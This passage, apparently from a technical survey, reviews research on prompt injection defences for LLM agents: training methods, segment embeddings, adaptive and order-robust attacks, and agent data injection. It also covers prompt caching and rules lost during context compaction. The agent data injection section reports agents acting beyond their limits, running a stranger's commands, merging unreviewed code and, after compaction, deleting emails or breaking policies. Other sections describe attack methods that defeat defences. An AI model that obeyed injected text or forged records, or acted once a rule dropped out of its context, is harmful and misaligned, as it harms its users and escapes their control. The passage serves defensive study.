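Here π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model being trained gives to answer y for input x, and π_ref is the same probability under a frozen copy made before training. The constant β scales the comparison, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the good answer becomes more likely, and the bad answer less likely, relative to the frozen copy.

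SecAlign can make a model much worse at agent tasks, although it originally seemed to do almost no harm to performance. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), some of whom had worked on the original, applied it to the much larger Llama-3.3-70B. The model's success rate on AgentDojo's tasks fell from 59.8% to 6.2%, while its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by only half a point.

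SecAlign's training examples always placed the injection at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In AgentDojo, the user's request comes after several instructions in the system message, so the model ignored the request and returned an empty answer. The training was supposed to teach the model to identify untrusted instructions by their label, but it learned to identify them by their position.

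Chen and colleagues put about half of the injections at the beginning of the data and took the good and bad answers from the model itself, whereas SecAlign had used answers from an older model. The success rate on AgentDojo was 84.5% with both changes and 15.5% with either change alone. The table gives percentages for Llama-3.3-70B. WASP is a web navigation benchmark, and AlpacaFarm has simple instructions and no tools.

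| Test | No defence | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: task success, no attack | 59.8 | 6.2 | 84.5 |
| AgentDojo: attack success rate | 14.7 | 0 | 1.9 |
| WASP: task success, no attack | 62.2 | 45.9 | 59.5 |
| WASP: attack success rate | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0 |
| AlpacaFarm: attack success rate, fixed attacks | 95.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| AlpacaFarm: attack success rate, optimised attack | 98.1 | 53.8 | 47.1 |

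SecAlign's perfect score against AgentDojo's attacks means little because the agent completed so few of its users' tasks. The jump in task success from 59.8% to 84.5% is also misleading, because the undefended Llama often repeated its tool calls or failed to produce a usable one. The new training happened to fix these errors, for reasons the researchers could not determine. On two other models, Qwen3.6-27B and Llama 4 Scout, task success fell by about two points.

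That small loss may be an underestimate. Dhouib and colleagues found that SecAlign++ reduced Gemma's performance more than twice as much on tasks that include following outside instructions as on AgentDojo.

### Labels attached to every token

A pair of boundary tokens marks only the edges of a text. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Instructional Segment Embedding* that this signal is likely to fade when the text between the boundaries is long, as with a novel. A log of several thousand lines presents the same risk. The paper's method instead labels every token inside the model.

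A language model first looks up a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, for each token. The same word gets the same embedding wherever it comes from. Wu and colleagues add a second list of numbers that depends on the source:

e_m = E_tok[x_m] + E_seg[h_m]

Here x_m is the token at position *m*, and h_m is a number from 0 to 3 that marks its source as system, user, data or the model's own output. E_tok is the usual table of embeddings, and E_seg is a small new table, learned during fine-tuning, with one row per source. Someone who writes untrusted text cannot forge this label, because the software assigns it and it never appears as text.

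Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models of 8 and 13 billion parameters and measured how often they resisted attacks. The labels raised the average resistance rate by up to 15.75% on a test of indirect injection and up to 18.68% on a broader set that included attempts to extract the system message. The models did as well on AlpacaEval as before, or up to 4.1% better. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (2025) builds on this method with a second learned embedding for each source.

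*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the embeddings of data instead of adding to them. It splits each embedding into pairs of numbers and turns every pair by 90 degrees, so that (*a*, *b*) becomes (−*b*, *a*). Instructions keep their usual embeddings. The rotation has no parameters to learn, and it preserves the lengths of the data embeddings and the angles between them.

To measure whether a model separates instructions from data, they insert an unrelated instruction into one part of the input or the other. A model scores well if it follows the instruction in the first case and ignores it in the second. ASIDE raised this score by 12.3 points on Llama 2 7B and by 44.1 on Mistral 7B, the smallest and largest gains among six models. It also reduced the average success rate of injections on four tests:

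| Test | Standard model, % | ASIDE, % |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 14.7 | 4.9 |
| BIPIA, code | 15.3 | 8.8 |
| StruQ's attacks, similar to its training data | 45.6 | 28.1 |
| StruQ's attacks, less similar | 45 | 36 |

Answer quality hardly changed, except for a drop on one of the two measures for Mistral. The remaining attack rates are far above StruQ's, but Zverev and colleagues trained on ordinary instructions without attack examples to isolate the effect of the rotation. Adding such examples might lower the rates further.

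They also tested Wu and colleagues' method and found almost no benefit, at most one or two points over the standard model, which had boundary tokens and a prompt that explained them. The two teams used different models and training data, and this comparison comes from the developers of a competing method, so it is unclear which result is more typical. Both teams tested small models on single exchanges, and neither tested an agent with tools. Developers who use a model through a company's service cannot add either kind of label, because both require changing the model.

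Current commercial models don't separate the two kinds of text very well either. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues put unrelated, harmless instructions into tool results. GPT-5 followed them in 52.6% of cases and Gemini 3 Pro in 74.6%, compared with 4.0% for Meta-SecAlign. Yet both commercial models resisted nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks. They may have learned to recognise suspicious requests more than to ignore instructions in tool results, which would leave them vulnerable to requests that look innocent.

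### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Most of the low rates above come from attacks written in advance. Greedy Coordinate Gradient uses the model's gradients to search for a string of tokens that makes the model follow the injected instructions. Against StruQ, it succeeded in 58% of cases on Llama and 56% on Mistral, compared with at most 2% for hand-written attacks. Against Meta-SecAlign, it succeeded in 47.1% of cases on AlpacaFarm, compared with 0.5% for fixed attacks.

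This method needs access to the model's weights and, in StruQ's tests, about 256,000 queries per attack, which limits who can use it. But Tree-of-Attacks, in which a second language model writes and revises the injection, needs only about 100 queries and no access to the weights. It succeeded 9% of the time against StruQ on Llama and 36% on Mistral.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found in *The Attacker Moves Second* that stronger attacks, adapted to the defence, get past existing defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues cite it when they concede that their own model remains vulnerable. The earlier figures, especially those for spotlighting, are therefore best read as success rates for particular attacks. Hines and colleagues discuss how an attacker might respond to each form of spotlighting, but they measured only variations on one fixed attack.

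### Agent data injection

The labels discussed so far are meant to separate instructions from data. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that makes one piece of data look like another, so it does not need to pass data off as instructions.

A single tool result often contains text that deserves different amounts of trust. In the issue about the failing test, the hosting site supplies each commenter's name, but the commenter writes the text. A stranger can write a comment that imitates how the tool separates records. The hosting site still treats it as one comment by the stranger, but the model may read it as two, the second apparently from a maintainer. If the user has asked the agent to follow the maintainer's steps, it then follows steps the stranger wrote.

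Choi and colleagues define the difference formally. Let *I* be the instructions, *D_T* the trusted data (such as author names), *D_U* the untrusted data (such as the text of comments), and *D_A* the attacker's addition. In ordinary instruction injection, the model responds as if the addition were part of the instructions:

LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ∥ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I ∥ D_A, (D_T, D_U))

In agent data injection, it responds as if the addition were part of the trusted data:

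LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ∥ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I, (D_T ∥ D_A, D_U))

The sign ∥ means that one text is embedded in another. In the second case, the agent still does its user's task, but with false information.

Programs normally prevent this kind of confusion by *escaping* punctuation, such as marking a quotation mark so that a parser treats it as part of the text. This works because a parser follows strict rules, but a model only estimates where a record ends. Choi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 with five kinds of inexact punctuation that no parser would accept as a boundary. They fooled the model in 35.8 to 43.3% of cases, depending on the kind.

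GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash answered questions about tool results, such as who wrote the first comment. The attack succeeded in 31.3 to 43.3% of cases when the results were JSON records and in 33.3 to 100% when they were descriptions of web pages.

Data injection differed most from ordinary injection in a full agent. Choi and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 on AgentDojo with no added defence, and 0.2% of 935 instruction injections succeeded, compared with 49.1% of 108 data injections. A classifier that looks for injected instructions detected 326 of the 935 but none of the 108, which contained no suspicious instructions. Another defence, which uses a second model to check whether the agent's actions fit the user's request, allowed 94 of the 108 because the actions did fit.

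The attack also worked on released products. Three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI) misread who had written a comment and ran a stranger's command. They could also mistake text in a proposed code change for a record of their own completed review, and merge the change without examining the code. Three agents that operate web pages (Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser) clicked a button the attacker had chosen. The demonstrations did not measure rates, so they show that the fault exists in these products but not how often it would cause harm.

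The coding agents asked for the user's approval first, but they based their explanation of the action on their own misreading, so a user would probably have approved it. Choi told The Hacker News that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had confirmed the attack, but that his team had not heard of any released or planned fix.

A label that covers the whole tool result cannot prevent this, because it marks both the author's name and the comment as data. The tool role has this limitation. StruQ's boundary tokens should have it too, as should embeddings with a single category for data, although Choi and colleagues did not test those methods. StruQ's success against imitation delimiters is consistent with their results, because its training taught the model where instructions end and data begins, but not where one record ends and another begins.

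Labels would have to distinguish the parts of a tool result. Choi and colleagues added six random characters to each genuine field name and told the model to trust only the fields that had them. The attack's success rate fell to 3.0% or less on the JSON questions, but in the full agent it fell only from 49.1% to 28.7%, and task success fell from 86.5% to 83.3%. Most of the attacks that still worked added a false entry to a list, such as a history of payments, and the agent included it in the total even though its field names lacked the right characters. Random identifiers also explain why OpenAI's Atlas browser resisted the attack on buttons.

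Filtering works less well here than it did in StruQ. A model may accept many kinds of punctuation as a boundary, so the filter has to remove nearly all of them, which also breaks web addresses and file paths. Accuracy on ordinary JSON questions fell from over 81% to about 70%. Embeddings could have separate categories for the tool's own fields and for outside text. Wu and colleagues mention that their method allows finer categories, but none of these papers tested such categories against data injection.

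Only one defence in Choi and colleagues' comparison stopped all 108 attacks. It used code outside the model to track where each value came from, and it reduced task success to 36.5%. A narrower measure may be enough for the comment in the repository. If the user asks for the maintainer's steps, the harness can use the author field in the hosting site's records to select the maintainer's comments before the model reads any.

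## The order of sources: tests with shuffled documents

A harness has to order texts as well as label them, and an attacker can benefit from the order. In *AgentDojo*'s tests (2024), injections worked best near the end of a tool's result, where they succeeded in up to 70% of cases on average against GPT-4o. A harness that shuffles the reviews or search results it retrieves would usually deny an attacker that position. In *ObliInjection*, Wang, Jia and Gong (2025) tested attacks when the order is shuffled.

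### One hostile text among many

The attacker writes one of several texts that a model will read together, such as one review of a product. The attacker knows roughly what the model has to do, but not the exact prompt, the number of texts or their order. The model either summarises 100 Amazon reviews, summarises six news articles about one event, or answers a question from ten Wikipedia passages. An attack succeeds if the model gives the attacker's sentence as its answer, for example "The product is useless!" in place of a summary.

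The researchers ran each attack in 50 random orders on seven open-weight models, most of them small, such as Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. The table gives the average success rates in percent.

| Attack | Reviews | News | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined Attack: hand-written, meant to come last | 5.9 | 22.2 | 26.9 |
| Neural Exec: optimised for one fixed order | 7.1 | 36.5 | 20.5 |
| JudgeDeceiver: optimised for several positions, with the other texts in a fixed order | 56.8 | 40.1 | 48.5 |
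| ObliInjection, limited to one fixed order | 90.8 | 85.3 | 91.0 |
| ObliInjection, optimised over random orders | 99.0 | 98.7 | 99.6 |

Wang and colleagues blame the weakness of the three earlier attacks mainly on the unknown order. The table only partly supports this, because it does not show how well those attacks work in the order they assumed. The fourth row suggests that an unknown order need not weaken an attack much. That version of ObliInjection also prepared its text for a single order, but it searched better for effective wording and still succeeded in 85 to 91% of cases when the order changed. Optimising over random orders added only 8 to 13 points on average, but much more for some models. With the news articles, it raised the success rate on Qwen-2.5-7B from 40.4% to 99.6%.

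Larger commercial models gave some protection as long as the attacker had no access to them. A text that the researchers optimised on five open-weight models worked on GPT-4o in 24.0% of cases. When they also used the token probabilities that OpenAI's service returns, which took about 120,000 queries, the rate rose to 95.2%. The resulting texts worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash in 87.3% of cases.

The usual defences did not stop the attack either. On the review task, it succeeded in 77.9% of cases against a model trained with StruQ and 63.8% against one trained with SecAlign. Starting every review with a label such as "Review 1 says:" left the average success rate at 96.3%. Removing one review at random, repeating this 50 times and taking the majority answer left it at 99.3%, which is unsurprising because the hostile review remains in 99 of every 100 such runs.

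Shuffling protects only against injections that depend on their position. An injection that works anywhere is unaffected, because its text is still in the context. Even one that works only in last place succeeds one time in ten if the harness shuffles ten passages, which may be enough for an attacker whose text reaches thousands of agents.

A coding agent also has few sources that its harness could shuffle. A test log makes little sense with its lines rearranged, and comments under an issue often reply to earlier ones. Tool results arrive as the agent works, so the latest result comes just before the agent's next decision. The models in these experiments had no tools and only wrote answers, so the rates above do not measure how often an agent would take a harmful action such as pushing code to a forbidden branch.

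### Position and recall

The order also affects how well a model uses harmless text. *Lost in the Middle*, a 2023 paper by Nelson Liu and colleagues, reported that models answered questions less accurately when the document with the answer was in the middle of the context than when it was at the beginning or end. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported that GPT-3.5's accuracy could fall by more than 20 points.

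They repeated the experiment with newer models. Each question came with 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and the researchers placed it first, fifth, tenth, fifteenth or last. They used 500 questions in each of four languages and measured

Δ = maxₖ eₖ − minₖ eₖ

where eₖ is the percentage of correct answers with the document in position *k*. A model that ignored position would have a Δ near zero.

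| Model, without extended reasoning | Δ in English | Average Δ over four languages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.2 |

The middle was still the worst position for most models, but with 500 questions, chance could produce a gap of two or three points. Extended reasoning made the results more even. Li and colleagues looked at 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with reasoning than without. In 38.4% of these cases, the model without reasoning had failed to compare or reconcile documents that contradicted each other. Agents often have to reconcile sources too, for instance when a comment and a test log point to different causes.

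But twenty documents take up only a small part of a large context window, and an agent may fill most of its window in one session. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) therefore measures input length as a share of each model's window. When the input filled up to about half of the window, models did worst with information in the middle. As the input approached the limit, information at the beginning lost its advantage, and models did better the closer the information was to the end. If current models behave the same way, the start of the context is a good place for the user's request in a short session but a poor one when the session is very long.

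The effect also depends on the model and the task. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) notes that some models favour the beginning and others the end. It also cites a 2025 finding that position hardly matters in realistic retrieval, where positional bias affects misleading passages as much as useful ones.

These experiments measure whether a model can find and use a fact. A rule such as "do not push to the release branch" is different because the agent has to apply it at the right moment without being asked about it. A model might quote the rule correctly when asked and still break it 50 steps later. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about where to put rules.

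### Repeating the user's request

A harness can keep the user's request close to the model's next decision by repeating it after every tool result. This is often called *prompt sandwiching*, because the untrusted text ends up between two copies of the request. AgentDojo tested it on GPT-4o and called it a reasonable defence against the attack used in the test. Several of the defences in the paper improved task success when there was no attack, perhaps because they put more emphasis on the user's instructions.

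*Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives later results for GPT-4o on the same benchmark. The table shows the percentage of user tasks the agent completed under attack.

| Tasks | No defence | Request repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Office work | 50.2 | 76.5 |
| Travel | 50.0 | 57.4 |
| Banking | 78.2 | 81.0 |
| Slack | 65.1 | 64.8 |
| Overall | 60.9 | 69.9 |

Repeating the request did slightly better overall than spotlighting, which marks the untrusted text and reached 66.2%. Nearly all of the gain came from the office work and travel tasks. Repeating the request made no difference in the Slack tasks, where attackers control a large part of what the agent reads.

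An agent can complete the user's task and still carry out the attack. *PromptArmor* (2025) reports a test in which an agent with the repeated request completed 76.4% of its users' tasks under attack, while the attacks succeeded in 29.9% of cases. These figures add up to more than 100%, so the agent must have done both in at least 6% of the runs. The method has this limit because reminding the agent of the user's task gives it no reason to refuse a second one.

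AgentDojo's developers doubted that repeating the request would withstand an attacker who expects it, because an injection can tell the model in advance to ignore later instructions. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences against injections that a language model had rewritten over several rounds, knowing only whether each attempt had succeeded. They found that fixed attacks had often made the defences look much better than they were. One classifier that had blocked every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini let through 28.0% of the rewritten ones. Ma and colleagues group the repeated request with other defences that only restructure the prompt. In their view, these make it harder for an injection to pass as a legitimate instruction but leave the model just as ready to follow one that does.

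They also found that attacks succeed far more often when the user lets the content decide what the agent does, as in "do what the issue asks". Repeating such a request cannot help much, because it sends the agent back to the stranger's comment. The request in the repository example is better suited to repetition because "fix the failing test" names the task and the ban on pushing to the release branch directly contradicts the injection.

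Repeating the user's words also puts them last. This helps if the harness has pasted the comment into a user message, because the Model Spec and the scheme of Zhang and colleagues both give precedence to the later of two equally ranked instructions. The same order could do harm with a model like the original SecAlign, which had learned to ignore whatever instruction came last.

### Why caching favours stable text first

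Prompt caching can reuse stored results only for the beginning, or *prefix*, that a new prompt shares with an earlier one. A language model computes the intermediate results for each token from that token and all the tokens before it, so changing one token changes the results for every token after it.

*Silent and Costly* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that caching can cut the price of repeated input to about a tenth and the delay by up to 80%, so harness developers have a strong incentive to leave earlier text unchanged.

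The researchers examined 120 caching faults that the developers of ten popular open-source agents had fixed. In 41 of them, the harness failed to keep the prefix the same. Thirteen of these involved a value that changed with every call, such as the time or a random identifier. Others came from assembling the same pieces in a different order or writing the same data in a slightly different form. Most of the 120 faults produced no error. The agent still gave correct answers, but it cost more to run and took longer to respond.

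PrivateGPT, a program for asking questions about private documents, made the common mistake of putting the exact time at the start of the system prompt so that the model could answer questions about the time. The developers replaced it with the date, which changes the prefix only once a day. This requires little extra computation, but the model no longer knows the hour. A harness can instead put the exact time at the end or give the model a tool for checking it.

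*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes an order that suits caching: tool descriptions first, then the fixed system prompt, then instructions for the particular conversation, then notes in the first message. The harness appends later changes, as Codex does, so the model may learn of a change one message late. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) also advises developers to keep values that change out of the system prompt, or at least to put them at its end. It notes that adding or removing a tool also invalidates the cached prefix if the prefix includes the tool descriptions. Offering only the tools needed for the current step limits what an injection could do, but it may therefore invalidate the cache each time the tools change.

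### What a timestamp costs

Suppose the agent with the failing test makes 40 calls to Claude Opus 5.5. The first context contains 20,000 tokens, and each later one adds 2,000 tokens of tool calls and results, so the last contains 98,000. The harness also includes a 20-token timestamp, which it replaces before every call. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists $4 per million tokens for ordinary input, $5 for input written to a five-minute cache, and $0.20 for input read from the cache.

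Let Lₖ be the length of context *k* without the timestamp, *w* the price of storing a token and *r* the price of reading one. If the timestamp comes first, the harness pays to store the entire context on every call and never gets to reuse it:

cost = w · (L₁ + L₂ + … + L₄₀)

If the timestamp comes last, and the harness ends the stored part just before it, the service stores each token once and reads it on every later call:

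cost = w · L₄₀ + r · (L₁ + L₂ + … + L₃₉)

| | Timestamp first | Timestamp last |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | 2,360,000 tokens, $11.80 | 98,000 tokens, $0.49 |
| Read from the store | none | 2,262,000 tokens, $0.45 |
| Timestamps | 800 tokens, under $0.01 | 800 tokens, under $0.01 |
| Total for input | $11.80 | $0.95 |

Moving 20 tokens makes the input about twelve times cheaper. With the timestamp first, caching raises the cost of the input, which would be $9.44 without caching. The model's output costs the same in both cases, so the total bill falls by a smaller factor. The calculation assumes that no more than five minutes pass between calls. If the user takes longer to answer a question, the stored results expire, and the next call has to store the whole context again.

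### Ordering the example agent's context

For the agent in the repository, caching works best when the vendor's instructions, the tool descriptions and AGENTS.md stay unchanged at the start of the context. While the context is short, recall is no reason to move them. Late in a long session, the model may use text near the end more reliably, which would be a reason to put the standing rules there, even though caching still works best with them at the start.

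Moving AGENTS.md to the end before every call would solve this, but a 5,000-token file would be billed at the full input price each time, raising the cost of the session from $0.95 to $1.68. Repeating only the user's request is far cheaper. If the request has 100 tokens and the harness leaves every copy in place, the 39 extra copies add about three cents. Nothing before them changes, so the stored results remain usable. The harness can therefore use caching and still keep the request close to the decision, as long as the repeated text is short.

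Caching conflicts more directly with removing untrusted text. Once the agent has used the stranger's diagnosis, the harness could delete the comment to keep it from influencing later steps. But if 60,000 tokens follow the comment, deleting it makes the provider process them all again, which costs $0.30 instead of about one cent. One such deletion costs little, but a harness that cleaned up after every tool call would lose much of the benefit of caching. Keeping the unwanted parts of a result out from the start is cheaper. Likewise, a harness that shuffles search results should do so once, when they arrive, and then keep that order.

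| Choice | Effect on cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stable text first, changing values last | Large saving | Strong: follows from exact matching and published prices |
| Important facts at the start or end, not in the middle | None, if the harness decides when it adds them | Moderate for older and smaller models; weak for the largest ones |
| User's request repeated after each tool result | A few cents | Moderate against fixed attacks; none here against attackers who expect it |
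| Search results in random order | None, if the order then stays the same | Helps against position-dependent attacks; ObliInjection defeats it |
| Untrusted text deleted after use | Provider must process all later text again | No test in these studies; the argument is only that absent text has no influence |

The reasons for using the caching order are thus cost and delay, which have little bearing on whether the agent will behave well. The evidence for repeating the request does concern behaviour, but it comes mostly from tests in which the repeated text was a task to complete. None of these experiments measured whether repetition also helps an agent keep a prohibition, such as the one on pushing to the release branch.

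## AutoGen and OpenHands: rules lost when the context is full

If the harness drops a rule when it shortens a full context, the order of the sources makes no difference to that rule. The harness may still have the full conversation on disk, but as *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out, the model no longer receives anything left out of the shortened version.

*Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a maintenance agent with a trusted rule not to delete release files unless a certain check succeeds. Comments, logs and tool results accumulate, and before the final call the harness drops the rule or replaces it with a vaguer one. The last request only asks the agent to finish the cleanup. Nobody has overridden the instruction hierarchy, but it can't help because the original rule is no longer in the model's context. An outsider could cause this just by supplying a lot of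 text, but an ordinary long log has the same effect.

### Eviction, weakening and misbinding

Santos-Grueiro distinguishes three ways in which a rule can fail between the history and the context:

| Failure | What happens | "Do not push to the release branch" becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Eviction | The rule is missing from the context | Nothing |
| Semantic weakening | The new wording allows something the original forbade | "Take care when pushing to the release branch" |
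| Misbinding | The rule survives but applies to the wrong object | "Do not push to that branch", just after a mention of a different branch |

A rule can be shortened without being weakened. "No pushes to release" forbids the same actions as the original. "Do not push anything" is stricter, so it is safe, but it would stop the agent from pushing its fix to the branch where the user wants it. Santos-Grueiro counts this as a loss of usefulness, not weakening.

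Misbinding is the hardest of the three to detect, because the rule's text is still in the context and a search would find it. It also has the least evidence, and most of the results below concern eviction and weakening.

### How full the context is

The advertised context window overstates the room available for a conversation. Santos-Grueiro calculates what is left, and how much text competes for it, as follows:

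effective budget = context window − fixed overhead − reserved output

data budget = effective budget − active rules

pressure ρ = candidate data / data budget

The fixed overhead consists of the system and developer messages, the tool descriptions and the latest request. Candidate data is everything else the harness might include, such as earlier messages, files and logs. If ρ is above 1, the harness has to leave out some of the candidate data.

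Suppose the window holds 200,000 tokens, the overhead takes 30,000 and the harness reserves 20,000 for the model's output. The effective budget is then 150,000 tokens. Active rules take 2,000, which leaves 148,000 for data. If the agent has collected 222,000 tokens of data, the pressure is 222,000 / 148,000 = 1.5, and the harness must remove 74,000 tokens, a third of the data. Dropping the rules as well would free only 2,000 more tokens, just over 1% of the effective budget.

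The 40-call session from the previous section ended at 98,000 tokens, so it would fit in this window. Like Codex, Claude Code shortens the conversation before the window is full. It has a model summarise the conversation once the estimated length comes within 13,000 tokens of the usable limit, according to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents.

### Replaying recorded sessions

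Santos-Grueiro replayed recorded sessions from two open-source systems to see what happens to a rule as the context fills up. Recordings from AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for building agents, covered 90 customer-service tasks and yielded 1,672 snapshots of the history just before a model call. Recordings from OpenHands, a coding agent, covered five attempts to fix software bugs and yielded 324 snapshots.

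The replay placed a rule either in protected system state or in an ordinary message early in the history. It then applied each system's *context managers*, the parts of a harness that decide what to drop, at pressures from 0.5 to 3. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the rule survived intact.

| Context manager | Place of the rule | ρ = 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
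| AutoGen, token limit | System state | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| AutoGen, token limit | History | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AutoGen, most recent messages only | History | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| AutoGen, start and end of the history | History | 43 | 26 | 15 | 4 | 0 |
| OpenHands, rolling window | System state | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| OpenHands, rolling window | History | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
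| OpenHands, summary | History | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Protected placement preserved the rule at every pressure. When the rule was in ordinary history, AutoGen's managers often lost it even at pressures below 1. The manager that keeps only recent messages did equally badly at every pressure, presumably because it counts messages rather than tokens. A long exchange of short messages can therefore push a rule out while most of the window is still empty.

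Two other managers, one in each system, never removed anything, so they kept the rule in every case. Above a pressure of 1, however, they exceeded the budget, which a real harness cannot do for long. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), another study of coding agents' source code, reports that mini-swe-agent lets its context grow this way and crashes when the context exceeds the window.

The replay worked from token counts without calling a model, so the zeros for OpenHands' summaries seem to reflect how the replay classifies a summarised rule. They don't show that every real summary would weaken the rule. Measurements of real summaries, described below, vary more.

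The recorded sessions also never came close to filling the context. The highest pressure was 0.044 in the AutoGen recordings and 0.113 in the OpenHands recordings. In the example above, 0.113 would be about 17,000 tokens of data in a budget of 148,000. The replay shows what these managers do when the context is full, but not how often that happens.

*TraceLab* (2026) found that 9.7% of its 4,265 recorded coding sessions compacted the conversation at least once, and that those sessions did so 3.7 times on average. The share was 4.5% for Claude and 18.4% for Codex, a difference *TraceLab* attributes to Codex's shorter context.

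### Checking that all the rules fit

Protected placement can fail too if there are more rules than the harness has room for. Santos-Grueiro proposes a check before every call, in which the harness first collects the active rules:

A⁺ = ⋃ applicable(P, X, α), for every α in C

Here P is the set of trusted rules, X the current situation (such as the user and the repository), and C the set of actions possible with the available tools. The model chooses an action only after the harness has built the context, so the harness includes every rule that could apply to any action in C. If these rules do not all fit, the harness must not call the model. It can split the task, find more room or ask a person.

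The overload test compared several methods on 48 constructed cases:

| Method | Model called with active rules missing | Harness stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the active rules, as far as they fit | 25 | 0 |
| The same, with some extra room | 20 | 0 |
| Check that all active rules fit, then copy them | 0 | 25 |
| Check that all rules fit, active or not, then copy them | 0 | 48 |

With the check, the same 25 cases still fail, but the harness stops instead of letting the agent continue with incomplete rules. Selecting only the active rules also matters, because a harness that required every rule stopped in 23 cases where the active ones would have fitted.

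Santos-Grueiro also describes a more elaborate design, ControlCapsule, which stores rules as structured records with their source and scope. It never continued with missing rules either, but it stopped in 27 or 31 cases, depending on the format, because the records are longer than the plain text. Santos-Grueiro claims no measured advantage for it over copying the active rules exactly after a check.

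A single user's few rules would rarely fail such a check in a large context window. The check is more useful for a company whose agent must follow hundreds of policies.

### When a missing rule leads to a violation

An agent without the rule may still avoid forbidden actions. Santos-Grueiro ran five models on tasks with neutral final requests, and the models never proposed a forbidden action in 90 runs. They completed the task safely in 60 runs, produced malformed output in 21 and refused unnecessarily in 9.

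This is only weak evidence that losing a rule is harmless. The rule was missing or damaged in 20 of the 90 runs, and even if agents broke missing rules 10% of the time, there would be about a one-in-eight chance of seeing no violations in 20 runs. The tool descriptions in every run also contained hints about the rule. In a separate, less controlled comparison on tasks with confidential documents, models disclosed a secret in 4 of 24 runs without the rule and in none of 24 with it. Santos-Grueiro does not treat that difference as proof that the missing rule caused the disclosures.

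*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) found a much larger effect. Each of nine tasks gave the agent a rule, filled the history with other work, and then asked for something the rule forbade. For example, a company forbade email to outside addresses, and the user later asked the agent to send a contract to an outside lawyer. None of the seven models broke a rule while the full history was in the context. After one compaction, they broke the rule in 30% of runs, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. When the models had never received the rule, the overall rate was 47%.

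Losing the rule explains these violations better than session length does. In the contexts that a judge model examined, the agents broke none of the rules that the summary kept and 38% of those it dropped. When Chen gave GLM-5.1 a summary without the rule, it broke the rule in 60% of runs. Restoring the rule to the same summary reduced violations to zero. With AutoGen's manager that keeps only recent messages, DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost the rule and broke it in all 20 runs.

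The two studies probably got such different results because their users made different requests. Chen's final request called for the forbidden action, whereas Santos-Grueiro's did not and left the agent a safe way to finish. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a case in between in *Lost in Context Compaction*. A user asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion, adding "don't act until I tell you to". After compaction, the researchers sent only a message such as "continue".

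The agent deleted nothing in any of the 100 sessions before compaction, but it deleted emails in 30 of them afterwards. The summary had kept the instruction in only 25 sessions, and 28 of the 30 sessions with deletions were among the other 75. In one of them, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to carrying them out, so deleting emails looked like the next step even though the user had not asked for it. Restating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13.

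In Chen's tests, compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for ordinary company policies, such as a $100 spending limit, but by only 6 for rules that a model's safety training already supports. No agent disclosed a customer's Social Security number after compaction, with or without the company's rule. Pushing code to a release branch is normal for a coding agent, so the user's ban on it is closer to the spending limit.

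Keeping a rule in the context does not guarantee that a model will follow it, either. In some of Santos-Grueiro's supplementary tests, with contexts of at most 512 tokens, the harness placed an exact copy of the rules at the end. Six commercial models proposed forbidden actions in 13.7% of runs with this copy, compared with 28.0% when the harness only cut off old text. For three small open-weight models, the rate was 34.5% with the copy and 25.0% without it. Those models were apparently too weak to apply the rules reliably even with the rules in the context.

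### What summaries leave out

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 44 real coding sessions with Claude Code. They used a language model to extract 269 user instructions and check whether each appeared in the next summary. The summaries kept 81% of them, but the losses were uneven:

| Kind of instruction | Missing from the next summary, % |
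|---|---|
| Features to build | 6.2 |
| How the agent should work | 35.9 |
| What the agent should not do or touch | 36.8 |

Salle and colleagues suspect that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task and drops prohibitions because it can continue without them, even if it does so incorrectly. An agent can also recover a lost feature requirement from the code it has already written, but a prohibition usually leaves no trace in the files.

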